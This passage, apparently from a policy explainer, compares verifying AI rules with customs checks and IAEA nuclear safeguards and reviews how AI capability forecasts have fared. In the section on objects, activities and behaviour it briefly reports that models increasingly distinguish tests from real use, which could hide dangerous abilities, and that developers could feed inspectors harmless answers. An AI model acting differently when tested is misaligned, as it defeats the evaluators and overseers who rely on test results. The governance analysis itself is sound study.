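# Predicting and verifying dangerous technologies: what institutions can and cannot check about advanced AI

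## What it means to predict and to verify a dangerous technology

Governing a dangerous technology first requires predicting what it will be able to do and verifying that people follow the rules about it. Both are much easier for some technologies than for others. An inspector can weigh containers to check whether a plant still holds all its plutonium. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, instruments that read the radiation from a container measure the nuclear material inside to within about 1 to 10%, and laboratory analysis of a sample is accurate to within 0.1 to 1%. No comparable instrument exists for measuring what an AI model will do next.

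### Why prediction and verification need each other

To predict a technology is to judge in advance what it will be able to do, when, and with what effects. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting similarly, but also includes how fast a technology spreads. The council, an American scientific advisory body, points out that nobody can know beforehand whether a forecast is accurate. It therefore prefers to judge a forecast by whether people made better decisions with it than they would have made without it. By this test, a forecast that gets the date wrong by three years but leads someone to prepare can be better than a perfectly accurate one that everybody ignores.

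To verify is to gather and judge evidence on whether a party is following a rule or whether its claim is true. A panel of government experts gave much the same definition in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007). Judging the evidence matters as much as gathering it, since no one can verify anything from camera footage without deciding what it shows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets a more modest aim, which is to give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. That modesty seems right, since even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, concedes in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that absolute assurance is not possible.

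Prediction and verification depend on each other, as a customs post shows. The officer checks goods against a list of prohibited items. If a chemist invents a new drug, an officer who finds a suitcase full of it may have no grounds to stop it, because it is not on the list. Whoever writes the list has to guess what will turn up. This guess is unusually hard with AI because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes.

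Prediction also needs verification to be useful. Suppose a forecaster correctly warns that smugglers will soon bring in a certain poison, but the officer cannot tell the poison from table salt. A ban will then stop the honest traders and hardly anyone else. It may never become law, because parties hesitate to bind themselves when they cannot see whether their rivals comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify each other's compliance. The United Nations panel accordingly recommended that states define their commitments, where circumstances allow, so that others can verify them.

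A drawback of that advice is that it pushes rule-writers toward whatever is easy to measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a developer must train a model with fewer than some number of computing operations. Even if inspectors could check this perfectly, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger people were worried about. A measurable thing that stands in for a danger is a proxy, and choosing one means predicting that the proxy and the danger will keep rising and falling together. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a rule applies, depend on such a prediction.

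### Checking a declaration

Most verification starts from a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds or does. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves nothing relevant out. Suppose a trader lands a hundred crates and declares on a customs form that they contain coffee. A customs officer can test whether the form is correct by opening crates on the dock, but that won't reveal another crate the trader landed elsewhere during the night. To test completeness, customs needs other methods, such as coastal patrols, purchase records and tips.

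Baker and colleagues divide the problem further, into four ways of cheating on a rule about AI chips, all of which a system of checks needs to address. Each has a customs equivalent. A trader can lie on the form, list a forbidden item honestly and hope that nobody reads the form, carry an undeclared load in a declared truck, or use a second truck that customs doesn't know about.

The first measure of a check is its detection probability, the chance that it reveals a violation that has occurred. Suppose one of the hundred crates holds cigarettes under a layer of coffee, and the officer has time to open twenty, chosen at random. The chance of picking the bad crate is 20%. If the officer notices the false layer in four out of five bad crates opened, the detection probability is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The IAEA also combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of recognising it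 as defective. Its planners commonly choose sample sizes to give a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which they call low, medium and high, but the true probability can be lower because instruments miss some defects.

If five crates are bad instead of one, the same officer's chance of finding at least one rises from 16% to about 59%. Sampling is far more likely to catch large violations than small ones, so someone has to decide how small a violation still matters. Nuclear inspectors plan around the "significant quantity", the amount of material at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

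The second measure is the false alarm rate, or how often a check signals a violation when there is none. Suppose the officer now weighs a load declared at 1,000 kg, using a scale whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kg. Even an honest load will rarely read exactly 1,000 kg, so the officer must choose how large a difference to allow. A limit of 10 kg, or two standard deviations, stops about 5% of honest loads, while a limit of 15 kg stops only about 0.3%. But if a trader has added 12 kg of undeclared goods, the 10 kg limit catches the violation about 66% of the time and the 15 kg limit about 27%. Changing the limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the officer needs a more accurate scale. With the standard deviation halved to 2.5 kg and the limit set at three standard deviations, or 7.5 kg, the check catches the extra 12 kg about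 96% of the time and still stops only about 0.3% of honest loads.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 loads contain contraband, and a check catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%, a typical setting according to the IAEA. The officer will stop nine smugglers and about a hundred honest traders. About eleven in twelve alarms will be false, even though the check looks very accurate. In practice, an alarm can only open an inquiry, which someone has to pay for.

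These figures don't measure detection across the whole border. A port may catch nine in ten of the smugglers who pass through it while the country catches almost none, because most use an unwatched beach nearby. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so the whole system's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest check. They add that this rule of thumb doesn't account for cheats who spread small violations over several routes.

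Verification must also be timely, which means detecting a violation early enough for others to respond before it does damage. The United Nations panel asked that detection leave states time to bring the violator back into line, to counter the threat, and so to deny the violator any benefit. If contaminated food reaches the shops three days after it enters the country, even an accurate laboratory result that takes a week comes too late to keep the food off the shelves. To decide how often to check, inspectors need to estimate how long a violator takes to get from the breach to the harm. That estimate is also a prediction, and it will go out of date as the technology improves.

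### How developers make an AI model

Developers train an AI model rather than programming its abilities line by line. They feed examples to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages of training. The first lasts weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. In the second, developers refine the model with narrower data and with feedback on its answers. The finished model is an enormous list of numbers. Developers can copy and run it, but they cannot tell what the model can do by reading the numbers, and the report describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

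All this adjusting takes a great deal of arithmetic, which developers run on AI accelerators, chips built for the purpose, such as Nvidia's H100. They use tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, housed in data centres, for the first stage. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a law firm's digest of the safety report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 30,000 of them working at 40% of that peak for ninety days would perform a little under 10^26.

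Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, so developers have to test for them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of chemistry questions, a programming task, or an attempt to talk the model into helping with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. One reason is that a model can do more after its release than it did in the test, because developers add software that lets it browse the web, keep notes and use other programs, and they can let it compute for longer before it answers.

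### Objects, activities and behaviour

An inspector may have to check an object, an activity or a behaviour. Suppose a guard dog arrives at a customs post. The dog is an object, which the officer can weigh and compare with its papers. Its training is an activity that took place months ago in a kennel abroad, so the officer depends on the kennel's records or on somebody who was there. Whether the dog will bite a child who runs at it next spring is a question of behaviour. The officer can provoke the dog in the yard, and if it stays calm, that is some evidence, though not much, that it won't bite the child.

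Plutonium and AI chips are physical objects that last, so a second inspector can repeat the first one's count. This is largely why Baker and colleagues would build verification around chips. AI also needs electricity, but electricity has too many other uses to be a good basis for verification, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

Counting equipment is not enough to verify an activity such as uranium enrichment or an AI training run, because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel raises the share of an isotope that bombs also need, and it could raise that share further than its owner declared. A data centre can train a forbidden model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. The activity may also end before inspectors arrive, and it can be invisible while it lasts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance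 Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Even with those tools, inspectors may need evidence from the data and the code, which the owner most wants to keep secret.

Behaviour is usually even harder to check, because the question covers situations that have not arisen yet. A tester can try ten thousand prompts, and users will then type millions of others. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a single good answer proves little. It may also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. The model's owner can also cheat by recognising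 an inspector's queries, from their wording or the address they come from, and arranging for them to get harmless answers.

Objects are usually easier to verify than activities, but there are exceptions. Customs officers can miss a diamond hidden in a shoe, while anyone with a thermal camera can find a furnace that runs day and night. The weights of a finished model are hard to classify because they are stored on a disk like an object, but a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Verification also depends on how much access inspectors have. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. An inspector who can spend a month inside a data centre and question the staff could well learn more about a training run than another inspector learns about the chips in a locked warehouse.

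## Forecasting when a technology will become dangerous

Policymakers usually have to write rules for a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

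Policy writers call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of Collingridge's examples is the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could still have changed almost anything about how people would use cars, but they had little chance of foreseeing smog or car-dependent suburbs.

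A strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid a new technology until its developers can prove it harmless. Collingridge preferred to limit the damage from mistakes by introducing a technology in small steps, choosing designs that people can alter later, and spreading decisions among many people. This is good advice for building power stations, but it is harder to follow once a developer has published an AI model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

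The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. In Collingridge's version, waiting at least teaches people what the effects are. With AI it may not, because a careful study of how people misuse a model can take a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model with a more capable one. Anyone who wants to act before the harm occurs therefore needs a forecast and has to decide how far to trust it.

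### How a trend forecast works

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to plot its past performance and extend the trend. AI progress is hard to plot because a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models, often starts out too hard to separate the weaker models and within a year or two is too easy to separate the stronger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting many benchmarks onto a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

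The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

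This calculation does not use release dates. When Ho and colleagues plotted the leading models' capabilities against time, the nearly straight line that resulted was therefore a finding about AI rather than something they had assumed.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. It estimates the current trend by fitting a straight line to the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. This line rises by about 14 points a year. It starts in September 2024 because that is when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for non-reasoning models, from before and after that date, rises by only about 6 points a year.

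No model falls exactly on the line, so Epoch AI also calculated a range. It refitted the line 500 times on slightly different versions of the data and allowed for the scatter of individual models around it. The line gives 168 for November 12, 2026, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave it a record score of 174, up from 169. The new model beat the trend, but the exact margin is hard to determine because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra had risen to 169. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar lift of two or three points, it would have been 171 or 172 on the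 scale Epoch AI used for the trend line. That is above the line but well inside the interval, so the record alone is weak evidence that progress has sped up. The evaluation group METR has separate evidence, from Anthropic's internal data, that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it at the same pace. Ho and colleagues point out that progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems help with AI research. They found that a forecaster who extended the line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. The error grows with time. Epoch AI's older line, extended to November 2026, gives about 146 points, a level that OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025.

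Detecting a change in trend quickly would help forecasters. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, provided that all the models sped up. When there had been no change, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On real data, the method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. This looks like a real change, but it would not have triggered the alarm, which they had set at a factor of 2.

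Even a perfect forecast of the index would not show how well a model will do at particular kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score when Lee wrote, and a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. High test scores also don't guarantee good work outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

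### Why single abilities can appear suddenly

A government preparing for a dangerous technology usually cares less about average capability than about one particular ability, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. That ability can develop quickly even while the average rises steadily.

Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, so steady progress can produce a sudden jump in scores. In the original units of Ho and colleagues, the best models improve by about 0.55 a year. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, its curve might have a slope of 8, and a leading model whose capability is half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty would score 2%. The leading model would score 60% a year later and 99% the year after that. On a benchmark with the same difficulty but a wide mix of tasks, and a slope of 2, the scores would be 27%, 52% and 77%. The models improve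 by the same amount in both cases, but the scores on the first benchmark would look like a breakthrough.

AI scores on very difficult mathematics problems rose sharply in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark early in the year. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 88%. The two models are between 12 and 13 points apart on Epoch AI's index, which is less than a year of progress at the trend rate. The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because other companies' models were already ahead of Opus 4.5 on the index by the start of the year. Still, few people who saw the earlier score would have planned for 88% by the summer.

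Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A run is a long series of fights, and losing any one ends it, so success depends on getting many things right in a row.

If an AI system must get 50 steps right to finish a task, and it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is about 0.5% (0.9^50). With 99% reliability per step, the chance is about 60%, and with 99.9% it is about 95%. A test of single steps would therefore show a gain of only about 10 percentage points, even though the system had gone from almost never finishing the task to almost always finishing it.

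This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that every mistake is final, but real systems can sometimes notice and repair mistakes. If a system repairs half its mistakes, a reliability of 90% works like 95%, and the chance of finishing rises from 0.5% to about 8%. At 99% reliability, the chance rises from 60% to about 78%. Many real tasks also contain one step that is much harder than the others, which makes average reliability a poor predictor of success.

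Developers do have one measure that improves very smoothly. The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a well-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. (This D is unrelated to benchmark difficulty.) The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as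 much text would take about a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.81.

The average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. A developer can predict this improvement before paying to train the larger model. But the formula doesn't predict whether that model will be able to do three-digit addition or find a flaw in a bank's software.

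In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did about as well as guessing and larger models did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

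Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If the answer to a sum has five digits and earns credit only when all five are right, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will score about 8%. At 90% per digit, it will score about 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became gradual improvements. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which gave no credit for nearly right answers.

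Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that gradual progress lies behind many apparent jumps. Useful or dangerous abilities could still appear suddenly in practice, because many real tasks, like the tests that show these jumps, give no credit for partial success. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a burglar who can open only four of five locks can't get in. A smoother measure gives useful warning only if somebody is already tracking it and knows what level is enough for the whole task.

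Later work partly supports each side. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring, so scoring alone doesn't explain sudden gains in ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when larger models would have it without the extra training. On some tasks, they could make predictions for models trained with up to four times as much compute. This is better than guessing, but it gives fairly short notice, especially while the compute needed for a given ability keeps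 falling. It also requires the forecaster to know which ability to look for.

### How forecasters have done

People have long published technology forecasts, but few have gone back to check them. The blog Cold Takes looked for systematic evidence on past futurists and mostly found that their records are hard to judge. One of the better cases is the list of 100 technical innovations in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), all of which they considered very likely to arrive before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged that fewer than half had arrived in time. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making foundation, considered Albright's method reasonable enough that repeating the assessment would add little.

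A government that had prepared for everything on the list would have prepared for more than fifty false alarms, technologies that didn't arrive on schedule, such as human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. We can learn much less from Albright's study about misses, meaning important developments that nobody forecast, because it began with a list of forecasts. To count misses, someone would have to begin with a list of important inventions and search for earlier predictions of each. That study would be more valuable for dangerous technologies.

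About 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than for the rest. A likely reason is that computing had a steady trend for forecasters to extend. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) offers some support for this. Of nine features of a forecast, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The writer Dan Luu, who also reviewed the records of futurists, found that people who applied a few big ideas to every question generally did badly, even when the ideas were right, and tended not to examine their past mistakes.

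Nuclear fission shows how hard forecasting can be when there is no trend to extend. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of this and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases two. He patented the idea and had the British Admiralty keep it secret, but he didn't know which element would work. Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but misinterpreted the results. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann finally found the evidence that uranium nuclei can split, and the United States tested a bomb about six and a half years later. Nobody could have predicted that date in 1933 by extending past results, because it depended on a fact about uranium that hadn't been discovered. Szilard's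 warning was correct, but it would have been hard to distinguish from the many warnings that came to nothing.

The largest recent test of forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the final round, each team could read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people who disagreed would change one another's minds.

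The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
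| The score AI reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% does happen now and then, so one such surprise would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been wrong about all of them.

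Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters again expected less change than the experts, and this time their forecasts were more accurate as a result. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

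Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Officials who can extend a trend themselves should therefore want good reasons before paying for an expert's opinion about the next two or three years.

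Benchmark results have surprised people since then as well. In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. The best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, which probably helped, and the first score was low partly because Phan and colleagues had removed questions that existing models could answer. Even so, the exam went from nearly impossible for models to mostly solved in 22 months. This was not a complete surprise to Phan and colleagues, who had written that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

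### Forecasting capability and forecasting harm

All these AI forecasts concern capability. They specify a test, a date and a result, so anyone can later check whether they were right. Governments mainly want to prevent harm, which is harder to forecast because it also depends on who uses a technology, how well others defend themselves, and how institutions respond.

If 200 criminal gangs each try to break into a hospital's computers once a year, with a 5% chance of success, about ten attacks will succeed. If a new AI model triples the gangs' chances, about thirty will. But hospitals can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. If those repairs bring the chance of success down to 4%, even against gangs using the new model, about eight attacks will succeed, fewer than before the model existed. Someone could therefore forecast the model's abilities exactly and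 still not know whether successful attacks would triple or fall.

Figures for real attacks can be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, Epoch AI described cyber incidents as flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 four months earlier, in data announced in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Perhaps defenders were keeping up, criminals were slow to adopt the new tools, or victims hadn't yet discovered or reported the attacks.

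Limited access may also have helped. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5.2 in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. Such limits may delay misuse only briefly. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best model with published weights did about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A forecast of harm therefore needs at least two dates: when a model first gains an ability, and when people who want to misuse that ability can get a model that has it.

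Forecasters disagree widely about extreme harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

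Their past records don't show who is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A few quiet years won't help much either, because having no catastrophe before 2035 would be consistent with both a 20% and a 0.12% chance of one by 2100.

A forecast of harm can also prevent the harm it predicts. If an engineer warns that a dam will probably fail within five years, and the owner reinforces it so that it stays standing, the warning was useful but would count as a false alarm in a simple tally of hits and misses. Forecasts of test scores rarely have this problem, because developers seldom try to prevent their models from scoring well.

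Agencies should therefore record the two kinds of forecast separately. An agency could record a 70% chance that some model will pass a certain hacking test by next June, and separately list its reasons for expecting that passing the test would lead to more attacks on hospitals. In June it could check the first forecast. If a model had passed but attacks hadn't increased, the agency would know that it had judged the technology well and should re-examine its assumptions about criminals and hospitals. In the meantime, it could ask hospitals to keep offline copies of their records, which would help against many kinds of attack even if the forecast date was wrong.

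## How nuclear inspectors account for material that could make a bomb

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are slow and expensive to make. This makes forecasting less important than it is for most dangerous technologies. An institution that tracks these materials has to notice when some go missing, early enough for other governments to respond, but it doesn't have to predict which government will want a bomb or when.

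The IAEA has built its inspections, known as safeguards, around this fact. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Inspectors call it diversion when a state takes some of that material to make a weapon, or for a purpose it won't explain.

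### Turning a danger into numbers

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90% for bombs. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more. Plutonium forms inside reactors when another isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing plants dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically.

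The IAEA sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. Counting only the uranium-235 makes stocks with different enrichment levels comparable. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, and so does about 42 kg enriched to 60%. The significant quantities are larger than a finished bomb needs because they allow for material a bomb-maker would lose while converting and shaping it.

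Inspectors also need to know how long they have. The conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would take to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The detection goal is the longest that a diversion should go unnoticed, and it determines how often inspectors visit. The goals below come from an earlier edition of the agency's glossary, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). They apply where the IAEA has not been able to rule out hidden nuclear work, and can be longer elsewhere.

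| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds or fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the workshops, practised with a harmless metal, and tested every other part of the bomb. The times do not include moving the material to the workshop or assembling the bomb.

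### From the declaration to the inspection

A check begins when the state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. The state then reports every change, including imports, shipments between plants, plutonium produced in reactors, and losses from radioactive decay. The IAEA compares reports from different countries, and a shipment leaving one should match a receipt in another. A state that wanted to leave out an import would need the exporter to leave it out too.

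The state also sends plans of each plant, which show the building's layout and how the material moves through it. Inspectors visit to compare the plans with the building, because a pipe that isn't in the drawings could carry plutonium past the point where they measure it. They then divide the plant into areas, choosing the boundaries so that they can measure everything that enters or leaves each one.

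Seeing the plans early helps inspectors because pipes are easier to inspect before a plant becomes radioactive. Under the original rule, a state normally had to send its plans at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later version requires the state to send the first information as soon as it decides to build.

Some plants are much easier to check than others. The fuel in an ordinary reactor comes in large numbered assemblies, so inspectors can count them, and a single missing assembly is a reason to investigate. In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is dissolved in liquid that flows through tanks and pipes, so inspectors have to measure it, and every measurement has some error.

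For each area, they calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the amount of material in the area at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is what inspectors or operators find there at the end. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 560 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 600 kg, so the MUF is 40 kg. That is five significant quantities, but whether it is suspicious depends on how accurately the plant can measure.

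Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. Once inspectors have measured a container of plutonium, they can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. A camera records the storage area between visits. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on the old measurement because they have an unbroken record of where the material is, called continuity of knowledge. If the camera fails or somebody breaks the seal, they may have to measure the material again, even though most such failures are innocent.

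In most years, the operator takes stock of all the nuclear material in the plant at least once, and inspectors check the result. They compare the plant's books with its reports to the IAEA, test a random sample of the containers, and send small amounts of material to a laboratory. Between these checks, they make shorter visits to meet the detection goals.

A cheating state can prepare for inspections. The IAEA lists several methods, including replacing stolen fuel assemblies with dummies, exaggerating how much material went out as waste, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left. Inspectors can detect many dummies by measuring radiation. Borrowing is harder if they visit both plants on the same day or arrive at short notice.

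Inspectors also use environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces in the plant with cloth and sending the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles that are very difficult to remove completely from a building. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5% and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's judgement that confidence in detecting secret high enrichment at declared plants improved dramatically after the IAEA introduced the technique in the mid-1990s.

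### How much material the accounts can miss

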